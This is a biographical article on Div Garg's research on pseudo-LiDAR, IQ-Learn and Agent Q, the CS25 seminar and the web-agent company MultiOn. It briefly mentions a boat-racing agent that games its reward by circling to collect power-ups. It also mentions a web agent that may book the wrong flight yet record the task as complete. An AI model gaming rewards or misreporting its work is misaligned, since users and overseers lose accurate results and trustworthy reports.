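# Div Garg: from Stanford AI research to MultiOn and AGI, Inc.

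## Education and research at Cornell and Stanford, 2017 to 2023

Divyansh "Div" Garg is an AI researcher and entrepreneur who co-founded the web-agent company MultiOn in 2023 and founded AGI, Inc., which builds agents that operate phones, in 2025. According to a guest profile on Matchmaker.fm, a site that pairs podcasters with guests, Garg is on leave from a computer science PhD at Stanford. Before founding these companies, Garg did research at Cornell on how a car can locate other cars with ordinary cameras, and at Stanford on how a machine can learn a task from recordings of someone doing it.

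An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as clicking, typing and buying, rather than only producing text. A web agent does this by operating websites through a browser. Many agents now run on transformers, the neural-network design behind modern language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of words or other items and computes, for each item, how much weight to give the others when interpreting it. Garg started CS25, a Stanford seminar on transformers, in 2021.

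In reinforcement learning, the designer defines a reward, a number that scores the results of a system's actions, and training shifts the system towards behaviour that earns more of it. Rewards are easy to get wrong. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for picking up power-ups, so it circled forever collecting them and never finished the race. Imitation learning uses no reward, and the system learns instead from an expert's demonstrations of the task.

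A policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, or "state". A Q-function scores how good an action is in a state, taking into account what follows. In chess, a move that wins a pawn but loses the queen two turns later should get a low score, or Q-value.

### Seeing in three dimensions at Cornell

Sources differ on when Garg finished the computer science degree at Cornell. Garg's website lists summa cum laude honours in 2020 and research at Cornell until May of that year. Wikipedia's *Draft:Divyansh Garg*, which a reviewer declined in May 2025 because of its citations, gives 2019. The 2020 date is better supported, because a paper from April 2020 still lists Garg at Cornell.

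Garg began building vision and navigation software for a student Mars rover in September 2017. A year later, he started research with the Cornell professors Kilian Weinberger and Bharath Hariharan. They wanted to address the high cost of LiDAR, the laser scanner that gives most self-driving cars precise 3D points. Cameras cost far less, but in 2018 detectors that used only cameras performed far worse, and the usual explanation was that cameras measure distance badly.

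In *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* (2018), Wang, Chao and colleagues, with Garg third of six authors, proposed a different cause. Their method, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019, starts with images from two cameras a known distance apart. The same point on a car appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and its depth equals the focal length times the distance between the cameras, divided by that shift. Mistakes in measuring the shift do cause depth errors, which grow quickly with distance. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a shift of 35 pixels puts a point 10 metres away, and a shift of 7 pixels puts it 50 metres away. Underestimating the shift by one pixel adds about 30 centimetres to the nearer point's estimated depth and about 8 metres to the farther point's.

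Earlier systems stored these depths as extra channels of the image. In that format, distant cars stay small, and the network blends neighbouring pixels at the edge of a car even though they may belong to surfaces many metres apart. Wang and colleagues instead computed a 3D position for every pixel, removed points too high to matter, and fed the resulting point cloud to existing detectors designed for LiDAR, which is why the method is called pseudo-LiDAR.

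On KITTI, a standard collection of street scenes, detection accuracy for cars within 30 metres rose from 22% to 74%, figures that match the results for locating cars in a top-down view. The KITTI leaderboard used a stricter measure, which requires a correct 3D box around moderately difficult cars. On that measure, the method scored 45.3% on the validation images, against about 10% for the best earlier camera system and 73.5% for the same detector with real LiDAR. In a control experiment that used the same depth estimates and detector but left the depths in picture form, the score fell to 6.6%, strong evidence that the format was the main cause of the poor accuracy. The remaining gap with real LiDAR was large, and it was larger for pedestrians, for whom the camera version scored 27.4% against 56.5%. Processing one image took about a second.

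Garg's website describes the paper as the first system for camera-only autonomous driving, which is an overstatement. The paper compares its method with several earlier camera-only detectors, and its tests cover detection in recorded images, not driving.

Two follow-up papers addressed the weaknesses. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019) adapted the depth network to faraway objects and corrected its estimates with a few points from a cheap, sparse laser scanner, improving accuracy on distant objects by 40% over the previous best. *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (Qian, Garg et al., 2020), on which Garg was one of four equal first authors, joined the depth and detection stages so that a single training process could improve both. It ranked first among image-based entries on the KITTI leaderboard when submitted.

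Garg's site lists three internships during these years. Garg worked with the perception team of Uber's self-driving unit in Pittsburgh in summer 2018, then on vision for augmented-reality devices with Google's Machine Perception team in summer 2019. The third internship, from March to September 2020, was in Apple's Special Projects Group under Ian Goodfellow, who introduced generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two neural networks against each other. Wikipedia's declined draft also lists an internship at Nvidia from June to September 2021, but Garg's site does not, so that internship needs better confirmation.

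### IQ-Learn

The work with Goodfellow contributed to Garg's best-known paper, *IQ-Learn*, which is largely about how to avoid adversarial training. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) thank Goodfellow for its initial motivations. The senior author was Stanford professor Stefano Ermon, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021. According to *Training Smarter Bots for the Real World* (2022), a news story from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Garg worked out and coded the algorithm over a winter break, and the mathematics came later. Ermon looked at the results and asked, "This is great, but why does it work?"

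The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to give high probability to whatever the expert did in each recorded state. It ignores the consequences of actions. A small error takes the policy into a state that the expert never visited, where it has no example to copy, and the errors accumulate.

Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this by inferring a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. In the classic version, an outer loop searches for a reward under which the expert does well and every other policy does badly, and an inner loop searches for the best policy under that reward. Later methods such as GAIL, introduced in a 2016 paper that Ermon co-wrote, train the reward and the policy together, adversarially. Each update to one changes the target for the other, so training is often unstable and sensitive to small implementation choices.

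IQ-Learn replaces both unknowns with one Q-function. The argument starts from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant in which the policy earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that setting the value of a state s is a "soft" maximum over the available actions a:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

The best policy then follows directly, with no separate search: the probability of each action is proportional to exp Q(s,a). The reward follows too. A Q-value is by definition the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, so subtraction gives the reward back:

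r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a state has two actions with Q-values of 2 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the policy picks the first action about 88% of the time and the second about 12%. The value V is the logarithm of 8.39, or about 2.13. If γ is 0.9 and the first action leads to a state of value 1, its reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. If the second action also led to a state of value 1, its reward would be −0.9.

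What remains is to find the right Q-function. Garg and colleagues maximise

E_expert[ φ( Q(s,a) − γ E V(s′) ) ] − (1 − γ) E_start[ V(s₀) ]

where E denotes an average. The first average runs over the expert's recorded actions and the second over starting states s₀. Inside the first brackets is the recovered reward, so this term grows when the expert's actions earn a lot. The second term subtracts the value of the starting states, which rules out the lazy solution of scoring every action highly. The function φ keeps rewards from running off to extremes. In one version φ(x) = x − x²/4α, which penalises large rewards, with α setting the strength of the penalty.

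Garg and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of states and actions and an unrestricted Q-function, this objective is concave in Q and has a single best solution. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, so the evidence that the method works in practice has to come from experiments. When the number of actions is infinite, as with a robot's joint movements, V has no simple formula, so the method trains a second network to approximate the policy. Adapting a standard reinforcement-learning program takes about 15 lines of code.

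The hardest control tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a program moves jointed bodies, and gave each method a single expert demonstration.

| Task | Best earlier method tested | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,081 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,108 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

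The earlier methods made little progress on the humanoid, the most complex body. On smaller problems, with no access to the environment during training, IQ-Learn reached expert performance at Acrobot from one demonstration and came close at CartPole. For Atari video games, which the system had to play from the screen image, Garg and colleagues used 20 demonstrations. IQ-Learn matched the expert at Space Invaders and came close at Pong and Breakout. On a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1, its scores were three to seven times those of SQIL, an earlier method. Stanford HAI wrote that the method could play Atari games "better than a human expert", which is more than these results support.

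### The Minecraft contest

IQ-Learn got a harder and more public test in autumn 2021, at the MineRL BASALT contest. Teams had to build agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen village animals and build a village house. Programs can't easily score a scenic waterfall, so the organisers supplied human demonstrations and no reward. Contractors watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt, and a rating system turned thousands of choices into scores. About 300 participants registered, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks.

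Garg entered as Team Obsidian with Edmund Mills, who later worked on MultiOn's Agent Q research. They had three weeks, and ran IQ-Learn on the supplied demonstrations with a recurrent policy network, which could remember earlier frames. This memory let the agent keep swimming, which means repeating one action many times, and stop beside a finished waterfall, where a policy without memory tended to wander off.

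The agent's failures included accidentally building a skyscraper by stacking fences and caging a villager instead of an animal.

The leaderboard supports the claim of second place overall. Shah and colleagues published it in a paper that lists Garg and Mills among its co-authors, and it shows Team KAIROS at 0.67, Obsidian at 0.61, NotYourRL at 0.55 and the next team at 0.05. The organisers thought that a second round of judging might well reorder the top three. KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task, while Obsidian scored highest at finding caves. Finding caves was meant to be the easy task, but even the top agents succeeded at it much less often than people do.

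Stanford HAI reports that Obsidian also came first in an imitation-learning category, and Garg's website claims a first place among entries that used only human videos. The organisers' paper describes the prizes in some detail, including ones for human-like behaviour and creative research, but mentions no such category. The claim is still consistent with the ranking, because KAIROS, the only team above Obsidian, had engineered parts of its agent by hand and trained an image classifier on about 82,000 human-labelled pictures.

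Stanford HAI also overstated the contrast with rivals. It reported that many competitors used human feedback to improve their agents during play, but according to Shah and colleagues, none of the top teams used online human feedback. Obsidian's entry also used some domain knowledge. Garg and Mills simplified the set of actions, removed idle moments from the demonstrations, and blocked the agent from ending an episode unless its confidence passed a threshold. These changes were minor compared with what KAIROS did, and second place after three weeks is still a good result for a general method.

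### How later researchers used and criticised IQ-Learn

The sharpest criticism concerns the recovered reward. Garg and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on the Hopper task and presented IQ-Learn as a way to discover what an expert wants. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows why a good policy cannot guarantee this. In the earlier example, adding 5 to both Q-values makes them 7 and 5. The policy still picks the first action 88% of the time, but that action's reward jumps from 1.1 to 6.1, and the reward for any step leading into the state drops by 4.5. The demonstrations fit both versions equally well. Only the penalty in φ separates them, and it favors small numbers, which is no evidence about what the expert wanted. High correlation on one task is therefore no more than an encouraging observation. Garg and colleagues acknowledge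 a related limit in the original paper: the rewards depend on how the environment works, so they do not carry over simply to a new one.

In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found that methods in IQ-Learn's family generally need extra regularisation to train stably, even though stability was IQ-Learn's selling point. They also found that these methods often mishandle absorbing states, such as a goal or a crash, after which nothing further happens. Their modified algorithm did better, particularly in environments with such states. *RAPID* (2025), a system for flying drones at high speed by camera, uses LS-IQ because fast flights often end in a goal or a collision. It also explains that LS-IQ penalises large rewards on a mixture of the expert's and the learner's data, one of its changes from IQ-Learn, which penalises them only on the expert's.

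The idea also applies to language models, which make a sequence of decisions when they write text, one per word or word fragment. The usual way to train them on human text amounts to behavioural cloning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recasts IQ-Learn as this usual training plus a term linking each decision to the next. In the worked example, the first action's Q-value minus the state's value is 2 − 2.13 = −0.13, which is the logarithm of 0.88, the probability that cloning would try to raise. On this view, IQ-Learn without access to an environment differs less from behavioural cloning than the 2021 paper's framing suggests, and much of what it adds is in the penalty.

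Researchers were still using the method five years later. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) treats it as the representative method for learning a reward from expert demonstrations, and *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) uses it as one of its baselines.

### LISA and Extreme Q-Learning

Garg's next project added instructions in plain language. In *LISA*, Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2022) trained a system on demonstrations that each came with one sentence, such as "pull the handle and move black mug right", but no markers showing where one part of the job ended and the next began. One transformer processes the sentence and the scene and picks a code from a small fixed list. A second transformer receives the code but not the sentence, and chooses the actions for the next several steps. Because the instruction can affect the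 actions only through the codes, each code comes to represent a reusable skill. Holding code 14 fixed, for instance, made a simulated robot arm close a drawer. LISA's advantage appeared when data were scarce. On the hardest BabyAI grid-world level tested, it completed 49.1% of tasks after 1,000 demonstrations, against 44.5% for a comparable transformer without skills, but with 100,000 demonstrations it fell slightly behind, at 69.8% against 72.0%. On 15 new combined instructions for the robot arm, LISA succeeded 20.9% of the time and the comparison transformer 13.3%. The paper describes this as nearly double, but it is closer to one and a half times. LISA also requires the number of skills and their duration to be set in advance.

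In *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023), Garg, Hejna and colleagues returned to ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards, and to the soft maximum V. Computing V means summing over all actions, which is impractical when there are infinitely many. Most algorithms avoid this by training a policy network to propose actions. In offline learning, where the system has only a fixed dataset, the network may propose actions that the data never covered and whose Q-values are guesses. Garg and Hejna, who share first authorship, borrowed a tool from economics. The largest of many random quantities tends to follow a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution. Fitting a number h to sampled Q-values x under that assumption means minimising the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (x − h)/β. The h that minimises it is exactly the soft maximum, so samples from the dataset are enough to estimate V. Reducing β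 moves the result from the average towards the true maximum. For equally frequent Q-values of 2 and 0, whose average is 1, β = 1 gives about 1.43 and β = 0.1 gives about 1.93.

Garg derived the theory and ran the offline experiments with settings tuned to each task, while Hejna ran the offline experiments with fixed settings and the online experiments. On three simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm, the fixed-settings version scored 72.5, 73.8 and 54.6, against previous bests of 65.0, 49.8 and 51.5. So the widely advertised gain of more than ten points holds for one task without tuning and for all three with it. Gains in online learning were modest. The ICLR conference accepted the paper for an oral presentation in 2023. The method's weak point is the exponential in its loss, which can grow very large when a sampled value lies far above the estimate. The authors left better stability to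 future work. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) addresses this problem by approximating the exponential with a polynomial.

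## The CS25 seminar and the founding of MultiOn, 2021 to early 2023

Garg began teaching in autumn 2021, while the Minecraft contest was under way. The course was CS25: Transformers United, a Stanford seminar in which most sessions are guest talks by researchers about their own work. Garg writes on a personal website of having "created and taught" it, but shares that credit with Chetanya Rastogi and Advay Pal. In the introduction that Stanford recorded for the first edition, the three say they created the class together. KDnuggets (2022), a data-science site, also lists them as the instructors, with the Stanford language-processing researcher Chris Manning as faculty adviser.

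The first session took place on 20 September 2021. The instructors wanted researchers from language, vision, biology and other fields to learn from one another. Stanford's schedule for that autumn lists Mark Chen of OpenAI on GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, and Aditya Grover on transformers in reinforcement learning, Garg's own field. On 8 November, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, presented GLOM, a proposal for how a network could represent the parts of an object and the whole they form. A week later, Chris Olah of Anthropic covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

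The instructors' lecture explained attention, the mechanism at the centre of a transformer. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the word's query against the key of every word in the text, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. The instructors of the 2024 edition compared this to using a library. The query is the topic a reader wants, the keys are descriptions of the books, and the values are the books' contents. The reader spends the most time on the best match but also looks at the others. In a sentence about an animal crossing a street, "it" should give most of its weight to "animal". The scores are turned into weights with the same exponential formula that IQ-Learn uses to choose actions.

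Comparing every word with every other takes a lot of computation for long texts, because doubling a text's length quadruples the number of comparisons. In the first edition's introduction, Garg listed this among the open problems, along with the lack of an external memory and the need to align models with human values. When the second edition opened in winter 2023, the introduction in Stanford's recording added controllability, since ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question. Its predictions included general agents that could do many kinds of task, and Garg was by then trying to build one.

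### Later editions and the online audience

The second edition ran from January to March 2023. Garg taught it with Steven Feng, a first-year PhD student, and a student from the first class. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had led AI at Tesla, opened the series. Stanford's schedule also includes talks by Jan Leike of OpenAI on aligning language models and Noam Brown on AI for strategic games.

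Stanford ran the seminar again in autumn 2023, with guests including Ashish Vaswani, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Class Central's *Stanford CS25* credits that term's instructor lecture to Feng, Garg and Karan Singh, and Garg covered agents. In spring 2024 Garg shared the opening lecture with Feng, Emily Bunnapradist and Seonghee Lee.

After that, Garg's role shrank. The 2025 schedule of Stanford's *CS25* lists one talk by Garg, on artificial general intelligence, although the colleague who introduced Garg in *Stanford CS25* still called Garg "our co-instructor". The 2026 schedule does not list Garg as a speaker.

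The seminar had a far larger audience online than in person. According to Garg's website, the first lectures were released on YouTube in August 2022. Stanford (2024) reported around 1 million views in total and more than 500,000 for Karpathy's session alone, making that session the second most popular video the university uploaded in 2023. So about half of the million views that Garg's biographies cite came from a single guest lecture. The seminar also let anyone attend its live sessions, in person or by video link.

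*Div Garg*, a profile on the organisation-chart site The Org, and Wikipedia's declined draft both give Garg's position as "Adjunct Faculty". Stanford's course material doesn't support that title. It lists Garg as a student, an instructor or a co-instructor and has a separate heading for the faculty adviser, so "co-instructor" is the safer description.

The other claim, also on Garg's website, is that CS25 was Stanford's first course on transformers. Stanford's catalogue entry for *Transformers United V6* calls it one of the university's "hottest seminar courses" but does not describe it as the first on its subject. The 2021 prerequisites were an understanding of attention or one of three existing deep-learning courses, so students could already learn about attention elsewhere at Stanford. CS25 may well have been the university's first course devoted entirely to transformers, but Stanford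 has not confirmed this narrower claim.

### Collaborative Robotics

At the start of the winter 2023 class, Garg told students that his day job was leading AI at Collaborative Robotics, a start-up developing general-purpose robots. Wikipedia's declined draft dates the job to 2022 and 2023 and calls him the company's first engineering hire. A promotional profile on Qwoted, a site that connects journalists with experts, lists him as the company's "first founding engineer". These accounts don't describe anything he built there. The job followed naturally from LISA, his work on controlling a robot arm with plain-language instructions.

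MultiOn's launch announcement, which Garg's website dates to January 2024, includes the robotics job in its account of how the company began. Garg was lecturing at Stanford, working at a robotics start-up and running a side project, and he wanted software to take over the repetitive work. This description fits the winter of 2023 well, when the second edition of CS25 overlapped with the robotics job.

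### Two accounts of MultiOn's beginning

Amazon's profile of the company, *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant* (Krishnan, 2024), starts with the other founder, Omar Shaya, who had worked on consumer AI products at Microsoft and Meta. It dates the concept to March 2022, when Shaya was studying business at Stanford. Shaya began work in July 2022 and met Garg, who was thinking about the same problem, "shortly after". MultiOn had a limited launch as a browser extension in January 2023. Amazon's Alexa Fund had invested in MultiOn by the time the profile appeared.

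In an early 2024 interview with Cerebral Valley, a newsletter about AI companies, Garg's account of the founding starts in January 2023. Garg describes building an agent on evenings and weekends, "hacking ChatGPT to make it work" because there was no GPT API (an interface through which one program can send requests to another). Garg said the agent got a million views on Twitter almost immediately after it went online.

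The remark about the API needs correcting, because OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 through an API since 2020. But developers still had no API for ChatGPT in January 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a website in November 2022 and did not open it to other programs until 1 March 2023. Before then, a program could get ChatGPT's answers only through a page designed for people.

These accounts can both be true if Shaya had the earlier idea for a product and Garg built the first widely seen prototype. The dates of their meeting are harder to reconcile. Garg told Cerebral Valley that they met in CS25, where Shaya was the only student from Stanford's business school. According to MultiOn's announcement, they met in a Stanford AI class in 2022, but Stanford held CS25 in autumn 2021 and winter 2023, not in 2022. If Krishnan's dates are right, the first edition was too early, so the founders would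 have met in the one that began on 10 January 2023, then joined forces and launched, all within three weeks. They may have met in late 2022, before the term started, though none of the three accounts mentions this. The simplest explanation is that the January extension was Garg's side project and that Amazon's profile later presented it as a joint launch.

The dated entries on Garg's website offer some support for an early start, though they don't confirm the January date. They include an essay on the future of software in March 2023 and two talks on autonomous agents in April, one to Stanford's language-processing group and one in an online seminar by LangChain, which makes tools for building on language models.

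The Cerebral Valley interview has Garg saying he worked on personalisation at Instagram, but this is probably a slip. MultiOn's announcement attributes that experience to Shaya, and Garg's website lists no such job.

The company's names also date from this period. In *The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON*, a July 2023 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Garg said that "MultiOn" was modelled on the names of particles such as the muon and meant a hypothetical particle that is everywhere at once. The company was incorporated as the AGI company, Inc., a name Garg was surprised to find available and thought might be useful later. Garg's next company, in 2025, took almost the same name, AGI, Inc.

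### "Literally the first agent"

Garg told Cerebral Valley that MultiOn was "literally the first agent, before 'agent' was even a term". Both claims are wrong. Reinforcement-learning researchers had called their systems agents for decades, and Garg had entered one in a Minecraft contest in 2021. *World of Bits: An Open-Domain Platform for Web-Based Agents*, published in 2017 by Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, applied the term to systems trained to click and type their way through small web tasks and flight-booking forms. Karpathy later opened Garg's class in January 2023.

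Agents based on large language models also came earlier. In December 2021, OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching, following links and collecting quotations in a text-only browser. OpenAI first trained it to imitate people doing the same task. WebGPT could only look things up, so it is a weak precedent for a system that orders dinner.

ACT-1 is a much closer match. Adept, a start-up Vaswani co-founded, demonstrated it in September 2022. ACT-1 took a typed request and carried it out through a Chrome extension, clicking, typing and scrolling to search for a house or enter a sales record. MultiOn used the same arrangement a few months later. Adept's demonstration also contradicts Garg's more careful statement to Cerebral Valley that MultiOn started on agents "earlier than any other agent startup". Stanford's 2025 speaker biography of Garg similarly describes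 MultiOn as the first AI agent start-up.

MultiOn's basic loop also had a published precedent in ReAct, a method from October 2022 in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that the loop followed ReAct, Garg agreed that it did at a high level.

Garg's narrower claim, that work on MultiOn began before GPT-4 and before AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source projects that popularized agents, holds up better. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and the two projects followed within weeks, so a January start would put MultiOn ahead of all three, but that date comes only from the founders and an investor. Adept had shown ACT-1 mainly in videos, without a general release, and MultiOn may have been among the first web agents that ordinary users could install and try.

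### Leaving the PhD

Garg started a company partly because of timing. Garg told The Cognitive Revolution that the best start-ups are "born during turbulence", and that it was right to begin while agents were still immature, even if making them work took five years or more. In the Cerebral Valley interview, Garg said that most AI researchers were not trying to build software that could order food or answer email for someone. Frustration with research prototypes may also have contributed. Garg had worked on ambitious ones at Uber and Google, but none had become a product, either because the company cancelled it or because the technology wasn't ready.

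Garg has described the departure itself in different ways, sometimes only months apart.

| When | Who | Status of the PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | Garg, in Stanford's recording | "Temporary deferral" |
| July 2023 | Labenz, on The Cognitive Revolution | On leave |
| January 2024 | MultiOn's announcement | Decided to drop out |
| Early 2024 | Garg, to Cerebral Valley | Dropped out |
| January 2024 or later | Garg's website | Leave of absence |
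| April 2024 | Garg, in Stanford's recording | On leave |
| April 2025 | Speaker biography, Stanford | Dropped out |
| May 2025 | Wikipedia's declined draft | Leave of absence |

The first entry shows that Garg had stepped away from the PhD programme by winter 2023, while working for Collaborative Robotics and before MultiOn had raised money. This complicates what Garg told Cerebral Valley about dropping out to start MultiOn, though the company's announcement gives the same reason. If Wikipedia's draft is right that the PhD began in 2022, Garg had been in it for a year at most.

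"Leave" is the better description up to April 2024, because Garg used it in front of a Stanford class, where people could easily have noticed a false statement about enrolment. "Dropped out" may have described Garg's intention not to return before it described the formal status. By April 2025 "dropped out" appeared in the seminar's biography of Garg, which makes a permanent departure more likely. The Org's undated profile describes Garg as "currently pursuing a PhD", but it also lists Garg as both MultiOn's chief executive and the founder of AGI, Inc., so it is poor evidence for any date. None of these accounts credits Garg with a completed doctorate.

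## MultiOn's product, funding and research, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 Garg gave The Cognitive Revolution two reasons for building MultiOn's first product as a browser extension. An extension works inside the user's existing logins, so users don't have to set up access to each service separately. The user can also watch the agent and help when it gets stuck, for instance by solving a captcha.

### From request to checkout

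Garg often gave ordering a burger as an example task. The software starts with the page's DOM, the structured list of buttons, boxes and text that a browser uses to display the page. It compresses the DOM into a short description that gives each element its own label. A planner, which in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4, reads the description and the request and picks the next step, such as opening a restaurant's page on the delivery site DoorDash. The software writes that step as a command in MultiOn's own small language, checks it, and converts it into a click or keystroke. After the page changes, the cycle repeats. The user can save an address and preferences in a notepad that the agent uses. When the burger is in the cart, the agent goes to checkout and asks for approval before it pays.

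Because the agent reread the page in each cycle, a person could easily help. Labenz, the podcast's host, asked it to add a colleague to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found the colleague's username but failed to select it, so Labenz clicked on the name and the agent carried on. In another test, Labenz asked for links to his three most-liked LinkedIn posts. The agent reached his feed but never returned any links, and he couldn't tell whether it had counted the task as done. Garg said that the model judged its own success, and that the team was testing a second model as a critic because an agent may book the wrong flight and still record the booking as complete.

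MultiOn also offered the agent to developers as an API. Krishnan gives the example of a price-comparison tool for a travel agent and reports that the company planned to charge developers based on usage. The API was still in preview in early 2024.

In July 2023 Garg expected that non-technical people could use the agent for simple tasks within about three months. This was too optimistic, as the product was still in private beta in January 2024, when Garg returned to The Cognitive Revolution for the episode *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg*. Labenz called it very limited compared with a human assistant. It had researched AI news and posted a tweet for him, though the tweet was below his usual standard. Soon afterwards, Garg told Cerebral Valley that the agent had run for 500 steps without issues, which is impressive for one run but is little evidence of how often such runs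 succeed.

At a summit at MIT, MultiOn demonstrated its agent by having it order a Tesla Cybertruck, which then arrived on stage, according to the company's newsletter. The demonstration suggests that the agent could get through an order form, though the truck was presumably waiting nearby. By late 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Evolution of AI Agents*, Labenz saw obvious progress but still did not consider the system a viable substitute for a human assistant. Garg was using agents mostly for groceries, other shopping and scheduling.

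### Users and funding

The company supplied all the published user figures. Krishnan reports more than 30,000 people on the waiting list in November 2023. In early 2024, Cerebral Valley wrote that over 10,000 users had taken part in the beta, while Garg described "a very active beta of 10,000+ users". Cerebral Valley's wording could include people who tried the agent once and left. Garg also reported 400% growth in one month, but did not give the number of daily or paying users.

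In July 2023 Garg said that MultiOn was partway through its seed round, an early sale of shares to investors. In January 2024 MultiOn announced its investors but not the amount raised. It named General Catalyst as the lead investor, alongside the Amazon Alexa Fund, Samsung Next, Maven Ventures, Albert P. Lee, individuals from OpenAI and early backers of DeepMind.

Later figures for MultiOn's total funding differ by a factor of six. NeuronFeed, a site that aggregates information on AI companies, counts about $5 million in disclosed funding and dates the latest round to April 2024. An undated page on Contra, a portfolio site for freelancers, advertises $20 million at a $100 million valuation. *The Man Who Made the AI Say "Please"*, an unsigned YesPress profile, gives the same figures and dates the round to May 2024. But it also says MultiOn was less than 12 months old at the time, which contradicts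 the January 2023 launch date it gives. Garg gave the highest total, over $30 million, in an April 2026 interview published as *OpenAI Offered Me a Million Dollar Job. I Said No* (Shibu, 2026). He also named Joe Lonsdale's firm 8VC as an investor, which the 2024 announcement does not mention.

Separate rounds could explain part of the gap, but a $5 million round followed by a $20 million one would total $25 million, still short of Garg's figure. None of these sources cites a regulatory filing, so the total, the valuation and 8VC's investment remain unconfirmed. General Catalyst's role is much better supported, because two of its partners commented on the investment in MultiOn's announcement.

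### Agent Q

In January 2024 Garg told The Cognitive Revolution that people learn a confusing website by trial and error, and that agents could not yet do this. The company's main attempt to change that came in August 2024 with *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), which trained a language model on its own successes and failures at booking restaurant tables. Garg was one of its seven authors, along with Chelsea Finn and Rafael Rafailov of Stanford. Rafailov had been first author of the paper on one of the training methods that Agent Q uses.

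A booking on the restaurant site OpenTable took 13.9 steps on average. Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, it will complete 14 steps in a row only about 49% of the time. Long tasks are also hard to learn from, because the result comes only at the end and does not show which step went wrong.

Agent Q deals with this by exploring many routes through the site. It treats each web page as a point in a tree and each possible action as a branch leading to another page. On every page, the language model proposes several actions. A second copy of the model, acting as a critic, picks the most useful one, removes it from the list and picks again, until it has ranked them all. The search then follows the action with the highest value of

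Q + c √( log N / (1 + n) )

where Q is the action's average result so far, N is the number of visits to the current page, n is the number of visits to the page that the action leads to, and c controls how much the search favours unfamiliar branches. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a page ten times. It took one action eight times and succeeded in six, and took another twice and succeeded once. Their Q-values are 0.75 and 0.5, but their full scores are about 1.26 and 1.38, so the search tries the second action again because it knows less about it. When an attempt ends, it earns 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the program updates the average of every action along the route.

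Training comes next. For each action, Agent Q blends the average result with the critic's ranking. If two actions on the same page have clearly different blended scores, they become a training pair, one good and one bad. The model learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from Rafailov's earlier paper, which minimises

−log σ( β log(p_good / p⁰_good) − β log(p_bad / p⁰_bad) )

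Here p is the probability the model now gives an action, p⁰ is the probability it gave before training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good action and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22. In theory, with accurate preferences, the trained model picks actions in proportion to their original probability times exp(Q/β). This is IQ-Learn's exponential rule with the original language model as a starting point.

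Garg's own account of the method on The Cognitive Revolution was slightly off. Garg described the paper's modification as DPO on whole attempts, but Putta and colleagues use that version as a baseline, and the full method, which compares single actions, beat it clearly. These are the success rates on OpenTable:

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, without further training | 18.6% |
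| GPT-4o, without further training | 62.6% |
| Llama after training on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
| Agent Q without the critic's scores in training | 75.2% |
| Agent Q | 81.7% |
| Llama trained on successes, with search while acting | 84.3% |
| Agent Q, with search while acting | 95.4% |

The main result was a rise in success rate from 18.6% to 81.7% after one day of automatic data collection. About three-quarters of that rise came from the simplest step, training on 600 successful attempts, and Agent Q's own method added the remaining 14.5 points. Searching during the task, by trying several routes before settling on one, added another 13.7 points.

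The comparison with GPT-4o favours Agent Q, because Agent Q was trained extensively on OpenTable bookings and GPT-4o had no such training. Garg presented the result as a benefit of specialising a model for one kind of task, which is fair. The scores also depend on an AI judge, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. It used the final screenshot and the list of actions to check the date and time, the party size, the user's details and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation.

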